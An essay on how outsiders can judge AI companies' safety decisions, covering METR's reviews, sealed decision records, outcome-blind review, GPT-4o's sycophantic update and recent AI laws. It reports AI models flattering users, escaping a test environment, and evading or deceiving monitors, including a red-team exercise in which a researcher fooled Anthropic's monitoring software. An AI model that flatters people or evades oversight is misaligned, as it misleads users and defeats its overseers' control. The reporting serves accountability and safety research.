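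The timing of outside review is a more persistent weakness. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before the board and the trust receive it. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes that outside reviews will in future be finished before the board's own review, but for now they arrive after the executives have decided. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after it.

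So far, the reviews with the deepest access have come too late to affect the decisions they examined. The Mythos 5.1 test came early enough to inform a release, but it was much shallower. According to METR (2026), it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR ran only a few tests itself.

Late reviews can still improve future decisions. They also let outsiders assess the company's judgment, which is the purpose of premise 4. But someone reviewing a decision months later usually knows that nothing terrible has happened, which may make them more forgiving. METR disclosed how much it relied on months of harmless use, so readers can allow for this.

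### How independent METR is

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable but can't publish details that would help attackers or competitors, so it would rather let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions but can no longer veto the evaluators' reports.

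Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Its policy also bars people who formally review a risk report, and their managers, from having a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic or living with them. METR did its work on Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by being critical.

Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has granted.

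METR's record is evidence that social ties haven't made it compliant, though the objection is reasonable. METR called the evidence in one Anthropic report inadequate and questioned whether another report was right about a threshold that mattered a great deal to the company. Friendly reviewers might still be slower to suspect bad faith, and that slowness would be hard to detect from their published work.

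Revocable access is the more serious problem. Even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to be tactful if they need the company's permission to return next year, and the company could stop inviting reviewers after a bad result. Only a law could prevent that, for example by giving government evaluators a right of entry, as the SAFE AI Act would. METR also cannot stop a release. That is a weakness if people expect it to regulate, but it matters less for judging decisions, which mainly requires access, expertise and the freedom to publish.

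A wider choice of reviewers would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If two teams could run the same test separately and get the same answer, the public would have to rely less on either team's character.

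### What outsiders know about Google, Meta and OpenAI

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run inside the company without its permission or control.

According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's account, the companies gave METR access to internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise,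 the redacted information was not important to its conclusions.

METR organised its findings around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a minimal rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three. Because this was a judgment about what could have happened, METR did not have to wait for a disaster to make it.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a part of the project in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher managed to disable or fool the software with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, which do much of their planning in writing, would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends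 on monitors being able to read and understand what the models write. OpenAI's Astra, released a few months later, could sometimes evade such monitors when instructed to.

In this test, an outsider tried to get past the company's monitors and could report both the weakness and why it was not yet alarming. A written safety argument could not have provided this information, because a company can describe its monitors accurately without knowing how easily a determined opponent would get past them.

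Less is on record about individual companies other than Anthropic. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and when METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete a similar checklist. OpenAI's system card for Astra openly reports some uncomfortable results, but a system card does not replace a risk report's argument that the remaining risk is worth taking. The Frontier Risk Report also covers Google and Meta, but it addresses only one danger during one month.

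Nearly all the detailed criticism therefore concerns Anthropic. This reflects what Anthropic publishes and which reviewers it admits, and does not show whether its judgment is better or worse than its rivals'. Suppose two companies each make ten mistakes in their safety reasoning, and reviewers can see 80% of one company's reasoning but only 10% of the other's. They would expect to find eight mistakes at the first company and one at the second. Ranking companies by the number of published criticisms would favor those that show reviewers less.

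## Decision records and reviews that hide the outcome

In the risk reports that METR reviewed, Anthropic was arguing for conclusions it had already reached. To judge how a company made a decision, an outsider needs documents written before anyone knew the outcome. A decision record is a dated file of what the decision-makers knew, expected, considered and chose. The company writes it when it makes the choice, unlike a registration, which fixes thresholds and forecasts before the tests.

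### What goes into a decision record

| Item | What the company writes down | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at hand | Test results, incidents and known gaps, with dates | Blaming the deciders for facts they learned later, or excusing them for facts they had |
| Options | Serious alternatives, such as a delay or a smaller release, and their costs | Pretending that the only choice was to release or give up |
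| Probabilities | A number for each main harm, including the harm from waiting | Words such as "low", which fit almost any result |
| Dissent | Each objection in the objector's own words, and the answer to it | Unanimity that nobody felt at the time |
| Deciders and their interests | Who had the final say, and whose pay or shares depended on the launch | Responsibility that belongs to nobody, and hidden conflicts of interest |
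| Time pressure | Deadlines, who set them, and any tests cut short | Passing off a rushed decision as a careful one |
| Reasons | Why the chosen option beat the others, and what would have changed the decision | Reasons invented afterwards |

It is easy to leave the available options out of a decision record, and a year later nobody may remember that a smaller release was possible. Objections are forgotten too. Engineers opposed Challenger's launch on a conference call the evening before, and investigators had to reconstruct the call mostly from testimony.

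People outside launch committees also make risky decisions. By one account, OpenAI's staff saw models escaping a test environment in May 2026 and let the test continue. A process built around product launches would not have recorded that decision. A company could require anyone who sees a safeguard fail and chooses to carry on to write a few lines about what they saw, what they thought it meant, and whom they told.

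A record can also be false or incomplete. The staff who took part in a decision are best placed to notice this, and METR recommends much stronger whistleblower protections so that the public can have some assurance that labs follow their own policies.

### Sealing a record without publishing it

In 1676 the physicist Robert Hooke published a string of letters, *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that they were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs. The anagram let him show that he had known the law in 1676 without having disclosed it to his rivals.

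A company can seal a decision record with a cryptographic hash function, which produces the kind of digital fingerprint suggested for registrations. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters, and there is no publicly known practical way to create a second file with the same code. The company adds a long random string to the file, calculates the code and publishes the code somewhere it can't edit later. When the company later shows the file to a reviewer, the reviewer recalculates the code and checks that it matches the published one.

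The random string prevents guessing. If the file contained only the sentence "We put the risk of grave harm at 0.2%", a rival could calculate the codes for 0.1%, 0.2% and so on until one matched.

A matching code proves that nobody has changed the file since the company published the code, but not that the company wrote the file honestly or sealed only one. A company could seal one record with a risk estimate of 0.2% and another with an estimate of 5%, and later open whichever made it look wiser. It should therefore number its records and let an outsider ask for any of them, and a missing file would count against it.

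If the company loses a file, it can't recover it from the code and would need a copy held by someone else. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed letters from scientists since the eighteenth century, and an auditor or regulator could hold an AI company's records in much the same way. Such a collection would attract thieves, so the company should encrypt the files and leave the key with a different organisation. A deposited copy would also remain useful if someone broke the hash function.

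Someone outside the company has to decide when to open a decision record, or the company will open only the flattering ones. That person should open records after serious incidents and also open some at random.

### How outcome-blind review works

In an outcome-blind review, reviewers assess a past decision without learning how it turned out. An editor who takes no part in the judgment prepares the file and removes everything dated after the decision. The reviewers estimate the risk, rate the decision and give their reasons. After they submit their ratings, the editor tells them the result. They may then revise a rating, but the first one stays on file, and they have to name the fact that changed their minds. If they can't name one, the change probably reflects outcome bias.

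The choice of decisions to review matters as much as the blinding. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 decisions were hasty and each carried a 2% risk of harm, while the other 900 were careful and each carried a 0.2% risk, then on average about two of each kind would end in harm. Reviewers who examined only the harmful outcomes would see about four decisions, half of them careful, and would miss the other 98 hasty ones. A random sample of 50 decisions would include about five hasty ones, nearly all of which would have ended well.

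An outsider should draw the sample of decisions from the company's numbered list. Reviewers could examine all of the largest decisions and a random selection of the rest. Almost every decision in a random sample will have ended harmlessly, so reviewers might assume that all of them did. To prevent this, the editor can add some decisions that ended badly, without telling reviewers how many, and exclude the added decisions when estimating how often the company decides well.

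### Evidence from medicine and law

Nobody seems to have tried hiding outcomes from people reviewing an AI company's decisions, so the evidence comes from other fields. When Caplan and colleagues changed the injury in a case description from temporary to permanent, the share of anaesthetists' ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Reviewers who don't know how severe the injury was can't let it affect their ratings.

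The file under review should be mixed with others, because a reviewer who receives only one may guess that something went wrong even when the outcome is hidden. In radiology, Muhm and colleagues (1983) went back to the earlier X-rays of patients whose lung tumours had been found in a screening programme at the Mayo Clinic. In hindsight, they could see about 90% of the tumours near the edge of the lung. A radiologist who receives a single old X-ray from a lawyer probably suspects that it shows something, and knows to look hard. A fairer test would mix that X-ray with ordinary ones and ask the radiologist to report on them all.

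Hiding the outcome from reviewers does not make them agree. Hayward and Hofer (2001) asked physicians to review 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals and found that the physicians often disagreed about whether better care would have prevented a death. An AI company's decisions are probably harder to assess than a hospital's, so each file would need several reviewers, and their disagreement should appear in the results.

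American courts face the same problem with police searches. Judges rule on warrant applications before the search. If the police search without a warrant, a judge usually reviews the search only after they have found something, because otherwise there is no evidence to exclude. In *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court warned that such later justifications were "too likely to be subtly influenced by the familiar shortcomings of hindsight judgment".

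Knowing the outcome may sway judges less than feared. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) asked more than 900 judges to rule on hypothetical police searches, and they ruled much the same way whether or not they knew what the police had found. This may be because detailed case law defines what counts as sufficient grounds for a search. A clear standard for a sound release might protect reviewers of AI companies in the same way, but nobody has agreed on one yet.

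Wexler and Schopp proposed in 1989 that jurors in malpractice suits against therapists should decide whether the therapist was careless before they hear what the patient went on to do. The jurors would still guess that the outcome was bad, because nobody sues over a harmless decision. A panel can't infer the outcome this way if it reviews a mix of decisions that turned out well and badly.

Changing names and dates in a decision record hides the outcome only in obscure cases. Any competent reviewer who read about a test of hacking ability at OpenAI in July 2026 would think of Hugging Face. A better remedy is to have someone outside the release team read the record in the week of the decision and seal a verdict before any outcome has occurred. Most of these verdicts would never interest anyone, but they would all have to be paid for so that one exists for the decision that becomes famous.

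### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

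OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is unusually frank about the decision to launch and gives enough detail to fill in part of a decision record.

| Item | What OpenAI reported | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at hand | Offline tests "generally looked good", and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. No launch test measured flattery | The scores, the number of users, and how strongly they preferred it |
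| Options | Launch, or hold back on the strength of testers' impressions alone | Whether anyone suggested a short delay, another test or a slower release |
| Probabilities | None | How likely staff thought it was that the testers had noticed a real problem |
| Dissent | Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag flattery | How many testers objected, how strongly, and whether anyone answered them |
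| Deciders and their interests | "We" | Names, roles and interests |
| Time pressure | None mentioned | Whether there was a deadline or a rival's launch to beat |
| Reasons | The good response from users who tried it | Whether anyone wrote this down before the launch |

OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call", but its staff reached that verdict after withdrawing the update, so hindsight may have influenced them. The missing test for flattery is easier to criticise without relying on the outcome, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The update also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

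OpenAI also relied on evidence that was poorly suited to the problem. People often like being flattered, so a trial that measures whether users like a model will favor flattering models as well as better ones. Anyone who had asked what the trial could detect would have seen this before the launch.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers. The developer Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over them. The answer depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those. If they also feel uneasy about 20% of the good updates, an uneasy reaction means the chance of a problem is 31%, up from 10%, which is ample reason to wait. If they feel uneasy about 60% of the good ones, the chance is only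 13%, though even that might justify a few days of extra testing.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If it shared the testing notes from all five, a reviewer could see whether the unease in April was unusual.

The company could also expect to reverse a bad update within days, which lowered the stakes, though not for anyone who acted on the model's advice that weekend. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. To check whether it keeps that promise, outsiders would need records of later launches, including those where testers were uneasy and nothing went wrong.

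### What the law requires companies to record

Companies now have legal duties to document some of their safety decisions. The most detailed list is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to five to 15 companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less documentation.

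| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the decision | Why the risk is acceptable, when that would cease to be true, and how the company decided to proceed | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Same as California |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office sees the full report, and the public sees a summary where necessary | The public. The state also receives summaries about internal use | Same as California |
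| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| How long companies keep papers | 10 years for tests and safeguards | 5 years for text they redacted | Same as California |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the underlying duties | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a decision record. A company must give the AI Office all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation, and may redact only what national security law requires. But the code's list of reasons for proceeding does not mention dissent or rejected options. Companies must also keep track of their "key decisions", but they need not compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. If a company compiles it after an incident, the file lacks much of the value of a dated record.

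Enforcement in Europe has only just begun. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and later, but not the rules for advanced models. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) describes fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent companies its first formal questions on 24 August.

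An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". The law, codified in part in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to explain what kind of text they redact and why, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so whether a statement is exempt depends on what the company had reason to believe rather than on what happened next.

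Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accuses OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Checking whether a document exists is a simple test that the law makes possible.

New York's legislators copied most of California's requirements. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act also lets the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad rulemaking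 authority. The regulator could presumably use that authority to ask for decision records.

Both state laws still depend heavily on outcomes, because companies must report an incident mainly if it caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's eleven months without a biological-weapons filter would probably not have qualified. California's law, SB 53, also didn't cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it asked the state to toughen the law in August. The EU code does better, because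 a near miss can require a company to update its report.

The state laws' risk assessments would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery, because they concern single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

### Candid records and lawsuits

A company's lawyers may advise it not to write any of this down. In September 2026, California's attorney general demanded information from OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and in November he sued. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. In a case like this, an engineer's memo warning of the danger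 would be valuable evidence of what the company knew. Sealing the memo would not help, since a court can order the company to open it.

Hospitals raised the same objection to reviewing their own mistakes. American states responded with peer-review privilege, which generally keeps a hospital committee's discussion of a case out of malpractice trials. In 2005 Congress added protection for safety analyses that hospitals share with specialised organisations. Neither protection covers the patient's medical chart, so the patient's lawyers can still get the facts.

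An AI law could divide the papers in the same way, protecting the opinions of outcome-blind reviewers but not the original decision record. Reviewers could then be blunt, but victims would lose a useful expert opinion, and a company might try to pass off ordinary documents as part of a review. There is also little direct evidence that the medical privilege has made patients safer.

This compromise leaves the engineer's memo open to use in court. Protecting the memo too would encourage candour, but it would deny the best evidence of recklessness to those who most need it, the people seeking compensation. Regulators could still see the memo, but they don't compensate anyone. The record should stay open to the courts, even though some staff will write less as a result.

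Companies have their own reasons to keep good records. *Catastrophic Liability* cites interviews by Decker and Rauhut with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field, which suggested that thoroughly documenting governance can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. But the benefit goes to companies that decided carefully. A lab that rejected a cheap safeguard for no good reason would be better off in court without a record, so voluntary record-keeping will be weakest at the labs whose decisions outsiders most need to examine.

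A company also can't rely on the excuse that its rivals keep no records. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1932 case in which an American court held a tugboat's owner at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. A court could likewise fault a company for not keeping a two-page record.

Legislators can make candour less risky without granting immunity. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York's law creates no new right to sue over a violation, though it leaves existing rights alone. Regulators could also fine companies for a missing record, whatever the outcome, so that keeping quiet carried a risk too. They can't compel honesty, and some companies will move the real discussion to a phone call and file a record in which nobody objects. Confidential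 interviews with a few of the people involved would uncover some of these cases.

### When the most open lab looks worst

The public knows about the testers' unease over GPT-4o because OpenAI disclosed it. That disclosure led to the headline on ISPR's *Perils of presence*, which says OpenAI overrode "concerns of expert testers" to release a sycophantic model. The headline is harsher than OpenAI's own account, and a company that had said only "we have fixed the problem" would have avoided it. Anthropic has a similar problem, since outside reviewers have criticised its reasoning in more detail than any other company's.

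Random sampling helps because it lets reviewers estimate how often a lab makes unsound decisions. Suppose reviewers draw 50 of one lab's records at random and find five unsound decisions, while a second lab publishes three excellent records of its own choosing. The first lab has shown that it decides badly about one time in ten, while the second has shown almost nothing about its error rate. But readers have to ask how the records were chosen to see this, and a headline about five bad decisions won't prompt them to ask.

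The economists Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 why withholding information can backfire. If outsiders treat every silent lab as average, the best lab gains by publishing. The labs that stay silent are then worse on average, so the next best gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst lab has no reason to publish. This works only if outsiders know that a record exists and think worse of a lab that withholds it. At present, outsiders mostly criticise the faults in published records and ignore what labs don't publish.

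Reviewers could discourage labs from leaving out dissent by publishing the same form for every company and marking each blank as a failure. A blank would then look worse for a lab than a note that two testers were uneasy. This would be unfair to a company with a good reason for secrecy, unless it could show the entry to a trusted reviewer instead. The form would also burden small companies, and large ones would learn to fill every box with something harmless.

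Mandatory disclosure would put companies on a more equal footing, but they might then publish only the legal minimum. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o went well beyond what the three laws would have required it to publish. If people came to expect nothing more than a standard form, outsiders could get comparable records from every company but fewer frank ones.
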